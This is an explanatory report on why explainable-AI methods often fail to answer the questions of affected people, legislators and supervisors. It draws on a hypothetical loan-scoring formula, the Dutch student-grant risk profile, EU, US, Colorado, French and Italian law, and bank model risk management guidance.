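# Why explainable-AI methods often fail to answer the questions of policymakers and officials

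## Who asks for explanations of automated decisions, and what counts as one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that builds methods for making the outputs of complex computer models understandable to people. The name goes back to a project of DARPA, the United States military's research agency. The aim is older, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a component for explaining itself.

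Interest in explanations has grown as public bodies, and regulated firms such as lenders, have come to rely on models for automated decisions. An automated decision is a decision about a person (the affected person) that a computer model makes, or that an official makes based largely on the model's output. Laws in several places require organisations to explain such decisions. Supervisors, the public authorities that check whether organisations using models obey the rules, also want explanations. But "explanation" has several meanings. The best-known explainable-AI (XAI) methods report how much each input influenced a model's output, which is often not what the person asking wanted to know.

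### From a form to a refusal

A hypothetical city office makes hardship loans to residents. Its application form supplies a model with three inputs, called features: monthly income in thousands of euros, number of missed payments, and years at the present address. The model combines them into a score.

score = 20 + 10 × income − 6 × missed payments + 3 × years at address

The office approves anyone who scores at or above a threshold of 50. One applicant has an income of €2,000 a month, three missed payments and four years at her address. Her score is 20 + 20 − 18 + 12 = 34, which is 16 points below the threshold, so the office refuses her.

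The formula gave the woman a score of 34, but the office set the cutoff at 50. With a larger budget, the office might have set the cutoff at 30, and she would have received the loan. Martens and colleagues note that real systems add further layers around the model, such as business rules, blacklists and whitelists. A full explanation of a refusal may therefore include factors outside the formula.

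Real scoring schemes can be nearly this simple. Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch Executive Agency for Education scored students from 0 to 180 to help decide whom to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) prints the whole points table. A student aged 19 or 20 who lived between five and ten kilometres from her parents started with 65 points, which the agency multiplied by a factor for her type of education. The factor was 1.2 in the lowest vocational track, which gave 78 points and the label "high risk", and 0.8 at university, which gave 52 points and "medium risk". Staff then followed instructions for each risk band when they chose whom to investigate, so the score had no automatic consequences.

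The Dutch agency worked from fixed rules. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing for policymakers, explains that machine learning systems instead derive their rules from a large number of examples. A loan office using machine learning would give a computer thousands of past loans, each labeled by whether the borrower repaid, and the computer would search for the weights that best fit the record. The result can still be a short formula, but it can also be a random forest, which pools the answers of many branching decision rules, or a neural network, which passes the features through many layers of arithmetic. People call these last two kinds of model black boxes because nobody can follow all their steps, even though every step is there in the computer.

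### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The loan formula is an interpretable model, simple enough that its weights serve as the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The refused applicant could do all three by hand with the loan formula.

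Organisations usually explain a black-box model post hoc, using a second algorithm to analyse the first, for instance by running it again with altered inputs. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that explaining one complicated system this way adds another complicated layer. The second algorithm can also misdescribe the first. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really did. Their example of an unfaithful explanation cites "employment stability" as a reason for a credit decision when the model never used it.

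Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as "your missed payments cost you 18 points". A global explanation covers the whole system, such as "each missed payment costs any applicant 6 points". Some official definitions of "global" are much broader. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interpret the definition from the European Commission's expert group on AI as including the organisation's processes, its design choices and its reasons for using the system.

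Two kinds of local explanation come up constantly:

- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in one output, measured against some reference case or group, the baseline. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing one. The equivalent for images is a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which the output was most sensitive.
- A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. With no missed payments the applicant would have scored 52, and the office would have lent her the money.

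A table in the Royal Society's briefing matches explanation methods to questions. Someone who asks how a model works needs an interpretable model or a simpler model that approximates it. Saliency maps are suited to asking which inputs mattered most, and counterfactuals are suited to asking what would have to change to get a different result. The table has no row for whether the decision was right, although the briefing lists "justifiable" among the qualities people want from AI.

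The Dutch case suggests that making models readable is not enough to solve the problem. The agency's scheme used three ordinary facts about a student (type of education, age and distance from parents), yet it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, which went unnoticed for more than ten years. Holstege and colleagues sorted the students of 2014 into three clusters according to how the scheme treated them. The scheme rated half the students in the worst-treated cluster high risk, compared with 3% in the best-treated cluster. An estimated 41% of students in the worst-treated cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% in the best-treated cluster. In 2024 the responsible minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. Anyone with the points table could have seen how the scheme worked, but they would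 also have needed data about the population to see which students it affected.

### How it works, and why it is right

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) defines an explanation as an answer, to an implicit or explicit question, that helps someone understand the thing explained. On this view, nobody can call an explanation good until they know the question.

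Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, using a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm as the test case, and found that the word "explanation" was used for two different things. Some explanations describe how a system works. Others give the norms and reasons behind a decision and behind using the system at all. The second kind is a justification, an account of why a decision is right under the rules that govern it. One expert said that a description does not establish that "the decision is correct, accurate, and legit".

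"You scored 34 and the line is 50" describes the loan refusal accurately and completely but does not justify it. To do that, the city would have to explain, among other things, why a *hardship* fund gives more points to people with higher incomes. It may have a decent reason, such as wanting its money back, but that reason is not in the weights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a similar mismatch among lawyers. They are used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument, but researchers gave them passages in which an AI had marked the fragments most relevant to its classification.

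Martens and colleagues also distinguish two easily confused questions: "why did the system deny me credit", which is about the model, and "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the world. The answers can differ because a model can predict well from a feature that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. For example, long residence might be correlated with reliable repayment without causing it. Staying at the same address for another six years would then raise the applicant's score without making her more reliable.

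Her options after the refusal depend on whether it was correct. If the office recorded payments as missed when she had made them, she needs contestability, the ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it reversed. If she did miss all three and the rule itself is sound, she needs recourse, which accepts the current decision as correct and consists of the steps she can take to get a different one later.

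### Four groups of users and five uses

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects with public agencies and non-profit organisations to distinguish four groups who want explanations in government: the developers who build a model; the senior decision-makers and regulators who decide whether to adopt it or who audit it; the "action-takers", such as social workers and employment counsellors, who act on its output; and the individuals whom the decisions affect.

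Their running example is a police early-warning system. A model uses records of dispatches, arrests, traffic stops, citizens' reports and employment to identify the officers most at risk of an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force, in the next twelve months. The department offers those officers counselling, training or different duties, and the number it can help determines how many officers are listed. Explanations have five uses in such a system.

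| Use | Who needs it | In the police example |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Developers | A force may rule an incident unjustified only long afterwards. If the model leans on the later status of the case file, information has leaked in from the future. |
| Trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators, action-takers | A ranking officer checks that the factors behind high scores make sense, such as many investigations over 15 years. |
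| Whether to intervene | Action-takers | Internal affairs staff decide whether to accept the flag on a particular officer or override it. |
| How to intervene | Action-takers | A run of high-stress dispatches suggests a spell of quieter duties. |
| Recourse | Affected individuals | The flagged officer disputes a wrong record, or changes what raised the score. |

The third use matters because even a good model is often wrong about individuals. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of home inspections for lead. If 5% of all homes have a hazard and 30% of the homes the model picks do, the model is six times better than choosing at random, but inspectors still find nothing at seven out of ten addresses. An explanation is useful here if it helps them identify some of those seven in advance. The fourth use requires more from an explanation, because choosing a remedy means knowing what causes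 the risk. The same researchers concede that explanations "are not truly causal".

The map leaves out two distinctions. Its "recourse" covers both disputing a decision and adapting to it, which are different things for the person concerned. It also groups the head of an agency with the regulator, though the agency head has to answer for the system and the regulator has to check it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports a grouping that separates these roles. Administrators assess whether an application is capable and compliant, while regulatory bodies audit it for fairness, safety and privacy.

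In practice, the first row of the table has received most of the attention. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that used these methods, found that local explanations were read overwhelmingly by engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before launch. Explanations seldom reached the people the models affected. The study is some years old, but it probably indicates that the standard methods best fit the questions of engineers and data scientists.

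### Four people, one refusal

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, studied what 24 people with little or no experience of AI asked about a system when they could ask anything. Half considered a score that the Austrian employment service had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and half considered a health wristband for older people. Each participant had half an hour to question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt the system.

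The participants asked nearly 400 questions. Just under half concerned the system's technical specification, and many of those came up only after the researchers had handed out a prepared list of questions. People wanted to know which features the employment score used, and mostly asked this unprompted. But about 40% of the questions were about why anyone wanted the system, who was responsible for it and how it would work in daily use. A personnel counsellor asked about the options for correction, and a job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. The proportions are only a rough guide, because the participants were voting on a proposal and had not just been refused something.

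The loan refusal would raise a similar mixture.

- The applicant would ask which facts about her the office used and whether they are right. Why does a higher income help with a hardship loan? Who can reverse the decision, and how does she reach them? If it stands, what would get her a loan next time?
- Her caseworker would ask whether the score is wrong about this particular woman. Does it leave out something the caseworker knows, such as a job that starts next month? May the caseworker override it, and on what grounds? What else could the office offer her?
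- The office's director would ask whether people who score 34 really repay less often than people who score 50, and why the line is at 50 in the first place. How many applicants like her does the office turn away? Could the director defend this refusal in front of the city council?
- An outside supervisor would ask whether the office applies the same rule to everyone and whether the law allows that rule. Do the points for years at an address shut out young people and recent migrants, and if so, can the office justify it? What records did it keep, and who answers for the mistakes?

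## What must an organisation tell a person whom a machine has refused?

The refused applicant has some legal basis for most of her questions, but it is spread across several laws. European data protection law entitles her to information about how a machine used her data. Credit law, in Europe and in the United States, entitles her to an explanation when a lender turns her down. If the lender is a public office, administrative law usually also requires it to give reasons. Legislators wrote these laws in different decades to address different problems, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

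### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the person has agreed to, or a statute authorises. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public body is most likely to rely on a statute, which must provide its own safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences.

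Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which began with a small dispute in Vienna.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a new or extended contract at €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had used an automated assessment and found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court. It had already told her a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it argued that its trade secrets excused it from disclosing more.

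The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in October 2019, because CK still could not tell how the company had arrived at her score. That judgment became final, but it got her nothing. The city of Vienna, whose job it was to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court had to work out exactly what the company should hand over, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert's minimum was:

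- the personal data that the company had turned into scoring factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, so that she could see, for instance, whether everyone in her age band counted alike

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

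The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information CK received, including the score, suggested that she was a very good credit risk, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford ten euros a month. "Equal weighting" did not seem to describe the calculation that led to her being refused the contract.

When the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let a person express her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language.

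The word "actually" rules out a description of how such systems generally work. CK was entitled to see the profile that the company had actually supplied to the operator. If that profile differed from the one that "equal weighting" produced, the company also had to explain the difference.

The judges also said that an organisation can't just send a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the organisation from giving an explanation. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an answer telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation in all but name, but they did not require it. The English text of the judgment refers to the person understanding *which* of her data the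 system used. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is a much more demanding requirement.

The city loan office could meet this standard fairly easily. It could tell the applicant that it had combined her income, missed payments and time at her address into a score of 34 against a threshold of 50, and that she would have passed if she had missed no payments. An office with a black-box model would usually need a post hoc method to produce the same explanation, and would then have to show that the explanation describes what the model "actually applied" to her.

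The ruling did not adopt the expert's list. With the formula, the intervals and her own values, CK could have recomputed her score, which is about the best check anyone could have on an explanation, but the judges thought people could not use that sort of material. Under the ruling, a company that believes its explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow a provision like Austria's, which as a rule denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

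CK's case also involved two organisations, one that scored her and one that refused her. Without further rules, the scorer could say that it had made no decision, and the operator could say that it did not know how the score was produced. The same court had addressed this problem in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the judgment as holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

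That helps people in CK's position, but the word "solely" is still the main limit on the GDPR right. In the Dutch student-grant scheme, staff made the final decision about whom to investigate. Whether they drew strongly on the score is a question of fact, and a student who had never heard of the score could hardly have raised that question.

### Two newer European rights

Two later laws drop the word "solely". Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data.

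| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the machine | The decision rests solely on automated processing | The organisation decides on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output | The assessment involves automated processing |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and in her view adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights | None specified |
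| What she can have explained | The logic involved, its significance and its envisaged consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| What else she can demand | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, a way to contest | Nothing further in the article | A hearing for her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision |

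The differences in the third row are easy to miss. An organisation could answer a GDPR request by describing how it computed a score. "The main elements of the decision" under the AI Act seem to include more, such as the threshold, the business rules around the model and whatever the caseworker contributed. The directive goes further in one respect by making the explanation part of a right to human intervention. A consumer who asks is entitled to deal with a person at the bank and to have the bank review its decision.

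None of the three would cover everyone. CK's phone contract would probably fall outside the directive, which does not treat a continuing service paid for in instalments as credit. The city's hardship fund might fall outside it too, since the directive covers those who lend in the course of business. Article 86 applies only where other European law does not already provide the same right.

The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, but the starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so on its face it kept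 its old date. But the right exists only against high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the chapter with the postponed duties. An organisation could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027, and a refused applicant would do better to rely on another right until then.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, lenders had to explain credit refusals decades before the current interest in machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or when the applicant asks. The lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards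 or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 34 and the line is 50" would be unlawful as a statement of reasons.

The official commentary on the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders commonly stop at four. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". An applicant who receives that notice learns which factor counted against her, but not what the lender found about it or how much it mattered.

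How does a lender pick the principal reasons from a scoring system? The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows others that give similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The first method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the second the average for all applicants. Suppose the loan office had these figures (each total includes the 20 points with which everyone starts):

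| | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | −18 | 12 | 34 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | −6 | 6 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | −12 | 15 | 58 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, she scores 12 points lower on missed payments and 10 lower on income, but higher on time at her address. The principal reasons for her refusal are then missed payments, followed by income. Compared with all applicants, she scores 15 points lower on income, 6 lower on missed payments and 3 lower on time at her address. Income then becomes the first reason, and length of residence might appear on the notice as a third. Both notices would be true and comply with the regulation, so the lender can choose the baseline even when anyone can read the formula.

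This works tolerably well for points tables. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular about lenders that use complex algorithms. Under the circular, a lender may not use a model for a decision if the model is too opaque for the lender to state specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender relying on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

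A second circular, in September 2023, concerned the checklist of common reasons on the sample form that accompanies the regulation. Lenders cannot tick the nearest box if the real reason is not listed. In the bureau's example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the kind of shop or goods.

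The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. The act, the regulation and the official commentary did not change, so lenders must still give applicants accurate and specific principal reasons. The circulars' argument was based on the wording of those texts, and a court could still reach the same conclusion. But a lender whose reasons come from an unvalidated approximation now has less cause to expect the bureau to act against it.

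### Colorado extends the idea

Colorado is applying something like the credit rule to a much wider range of decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces an earlier AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. But the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", so it is not entirely clear whether they apply to government agencies.

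The machine need not have decided alone, but its output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome. After an adverse decision, the organisation has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also tell the person how to find out which system it was, who developed it, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. She can then have factual errors in her data corrected, but not predictions or scores. She can also obtain, "to the extent commercially reasonable", a review by a trained person who does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output, so the organisation needs an explanation for its own staff as well.

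The statute does not require reasons for the refusal, but it leaves the detail of these notices to the state's attorney general. In August 2026 the attorney general's office proposed requiring reasons, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). An organisation would have to give the principal reasons specifically. If a reason is an inference about the person, the organisation would have to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if it is a score, disclose the score. An organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. The proposal is close to the position that the federal bureau withdrew a year earlier, and it would apply well beyond lending.

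However, two of the draft's example notices would both meet its requirements, but one explains more than the other. In the first, an applicant for help with the costs of buying a home learns that her income is above the programme's limit of $75,000 and that this means an automatic refusal. She can see the rule and how it applied to her. In the second, a student learns that he is getting only half of his tuition fees, and that the principal reasons are his income, information in his bank statements and his school grades. He can't tell from this whether his family earns too much or his grades are too low.

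An employer that tells a rejected job applicant it considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If it tells her that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised this problem in a comment on a revised draft of 6 October, which Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced the system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, which the draft's phrase "principal reasons" tends to blur.

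In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the United States Chamber of Commerce that the October draft requires more than the statute does. The draft would make organisations name each source of personal data, though the Chamber thinks categories should be enough, and disclose final scores, which the Chamber fears would help people reverse-engineer a model. The draft also presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw objects that a competent reviewer will often reach the same conclusion as a good system for independent reasons. This is a fair point about causation, although the draft lets organisations rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

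The Chamber also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans, such as threshold checks. This request would matter more because, depending on the wording, it might fully exempt a scheme like the Dutch points table on the ground that a person set the points.

Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, have asked for stronger rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office was to consider comments submitted by 26 October 2026, or later if the hearing continued past that date, and must adopt the final rules before the law takes effect.

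California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's are narrower, applying only to businesses above certain thresholds and only to decisions in which no human is meaningfully involved. They entitle a person to learn how the system processed her information, including the parameters and the specific output. Colorado accepts the refusal notice that a lender already sends under federal law, provided it also contains the extra information the state requires.

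### When the machine belongs to the state

Public bodies must often give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use a computer. French law, for example, requires authorities to state in writing the legal and factual grounds for many unfavourable individual decisions. The authority must therefore justify the decision, and a statement of how it computed the result would not meet that requirement.

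In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled on a law that allowed authorities to take some individual decisions solely by algorithm. A group of senators had challenged the law, but the Council upheld it because of the guarantees that came with it. The authority has to state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how the algorithm worked. The person can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

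The Council then drew two consequences that go further than anything in the GDPR judgment. First, the authority must understand and control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated her case. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Second, if the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a legally protected secret, it may not decide solely by that algorithm. In CK's situation, European law requires the organisation to give the secret to a court or supervisor. Colorado lets the organisation keep its secret if it tells the person that it is withholding something. The French rule requires the authority to find another way to decide.

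French regulations also list what a person can obtain on request: how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and their sources, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's situation, and the operations it carried out. This list is similar to the one the expert drew up in Vienna.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, addressed justification more directly in judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Some received posts far from home and in types of school they had not preferred, while lower-ranked colleagues received better ones. The judges did not object to using an algorithm for a large, routine task, but they treated it as an administrative rule in mathematical form, subject to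 the same principles as any other administrative rule. They held that the formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can follow. The teachers' inability to find out how the ministry had allocated the posts was enough to make the procedure defective.

Under that standard the city loan office would have to explain more than any of the credit or data protection laws require. It would have to identify the provision of its loan scheme that lets it count a higher income in an applicant's favour, and a judge could ask whether that was a reasonable way to run a hardship fund.

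### Nine questions in the legal texts

In the applicant's words, the laws and rulings contain at least the following distinct questions.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Did a machine take part, and how much did its output count? | AI Act, Colorado, French law |
| Which data about me did it use, where did they come from, and are they right? | GDPR, Colorado, French law |
| How did my data lead to this result? | GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive, California, French law |
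| What were the main reasons for refusing me? | Regulation B, Colorado's draft rules, and probably the AI Act's "main elements of the decision" |
| Would different data have changed the result? | The suggestion in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment |
| What does this result mean for me from now on? | GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive |
| Which legal rule allows this decision, and does it fit my case? | The French duty to give reasons, the Italian ruling |
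| Who can look at the decision again and change it? | GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive, Colorado, French law |
| Is the explanation I received true? | "Actually applied" in the GDPR judgment, the accuracy requirement in the commentary on Regulation B |

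## What do supervisors and senior officials ask about a whole system?

A supervisor who checks a lender, or an official in charge of an agency that uses a model, has to think about thousands of decisions, while a refused applicant asks about one. Supervisors and officials mostly ask whether the model suits its purpose, where it stops working, whether it treats groups of people fairly, who is responsible for it, and what evidence supports the answers. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. They write that explanations of single outputs matter more to customers, while explanations of a model's overall behaviour matter more to developers, validators and regulators.

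Many of the most detailed rules come from banking, where a bad model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices.

### What a bank examiner looks for

By June 2026, American bank regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of the country's banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use in September.

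The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, followed in November with its own framework, mainly for generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The OCC calls all of this "Super Intelligence", after a recent executive order. The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six headings (OCC, 2026).

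| Heading | What the examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits the system to take |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is not fit for purpose |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system, and who is accountable for its use |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect and contain a failure, and recover from it, while critical business continues |
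| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

An examiner might have to trace a particular output to answer some of these questions, but none of the headings is about why the system produced it. The OCC also suggests that banks may rank systems by what could happen if they fail instead of by how technically sophisticated they are. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the city's loan formula may deserve more scrutiny than a neural network that helps write the city's newsletter, even though only the formula is readable.

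The framework guides examiners. It establishes no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Checking the loan formula as a bank would

Supervisors call the underlying practice "model risk management". Model risk is the potential for financial loss or other damage when an organisation relies on a model that is wrong, or uses a sound model for something it can't do. Managing it consists largely of documentation, independent validation, monitoring and what American regulators call "effective challenge". The city loan office's formula can illustrate each of these, although the office is not a bank.

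The developer first documents the model's purpose, data, assumptions and limits. For the loan formula, the developer should record which past loans the office learned from, why a year at the same address is worth three points, and which residents the data barely cover, such as people who have just moved to the city.

Someone who did not build the model then validates it. The validator checks its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense, and might ask why three years at an address earn as many points as an extra €900 of monthly income. The validator also does outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards. If the office expected nine in ten borrowers with scores between 50 and 60 to repay, and only seven in ten did, the formula or the threshold needs work. Outcomes analysis can't cover rejected applicants, such as the woman who scored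 34, because the office will never learn whether they would have repaid.

Monitoring continues after launch because a model can go wrong even if nobody changes it. If rents rise and people have to move more often, applicants will, on average, have spent fewer years at their current address. The office will then refuse more of them, even though they are no less likely to repay.

The definition of effective challenge that American regulators now use requires the people who check a model to have enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. An analyst who correctly says that the formula shuts out newcomers would not meet that definition if the director could ignore them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) draws on earlier work on accountability to show why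 this matters for explanations. When only developers use them, the same people supply the information about a model, judge it, and decide what to do about it.

Explainable-AI methods have a place in this process. O'Shaughnessy thinks they fit it better than they fit strict legal tests, because validators already expect to run many tests, none of which is conclusive. If a feature attribution showed that a black-box lending model relied heavily on address, a validator would have good reason to check whether address was a proxy for ethnicity. The validator would need data on the applicants to find out, because the attribution alone would not show it.

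### The United States replaced its guidance in April 2026

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was the standard American text for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with shorter guidance, but much of the literature on explainability still cites SR 11-7 as current.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge. But the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They may still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, was also non-binding, so this is partly a change of emphasis, but an examiner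 who finds a model that nobody at the bank can explain now probably has less to cite when objecting to it.

The new text also has little on explainability. It mentions interpretability measures as one kind of assessment that may be more practical, for some models, than evaluating their theoretical construction. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew more specific material the same day: its handbook booklet on model risk management and guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that the booklet required a bank with a hard-to-evaluate model to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use.

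The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, which is why the OCC's November framework concentrates on them. It also leaves out simple arithmetic, and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The loan office's formula would probably count as a model if its weights had been estimated from repayment records, but it might not if a committee had simply agreed on them. The Dutch student-grant scheme, which used a fixed table of points, shows how much harm fixed rules of this kind can do.

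### Canada's deadline of May 2027

Canada has taken the opposite approach. Its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of its guideline on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. Institutions have until 1 May 2027 to prepare, though some had asked for three years.

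OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model broadly enough to include one built on judgment, so a committee's points table would count. All the institutions in its scope have to identify their models, rate the risk of each and keep an inventory of those whose risk is more than negligible. For each model in the inventory they record, among other things:

- who owns, developed, reviewed and approved it
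- where its data come from
- the approved uses and known limitations
- the dates of the last review and the next one

An inspector could learn a lot from such a record about who is responsible for a model, and for what, without an explanation of how the model computes a score.

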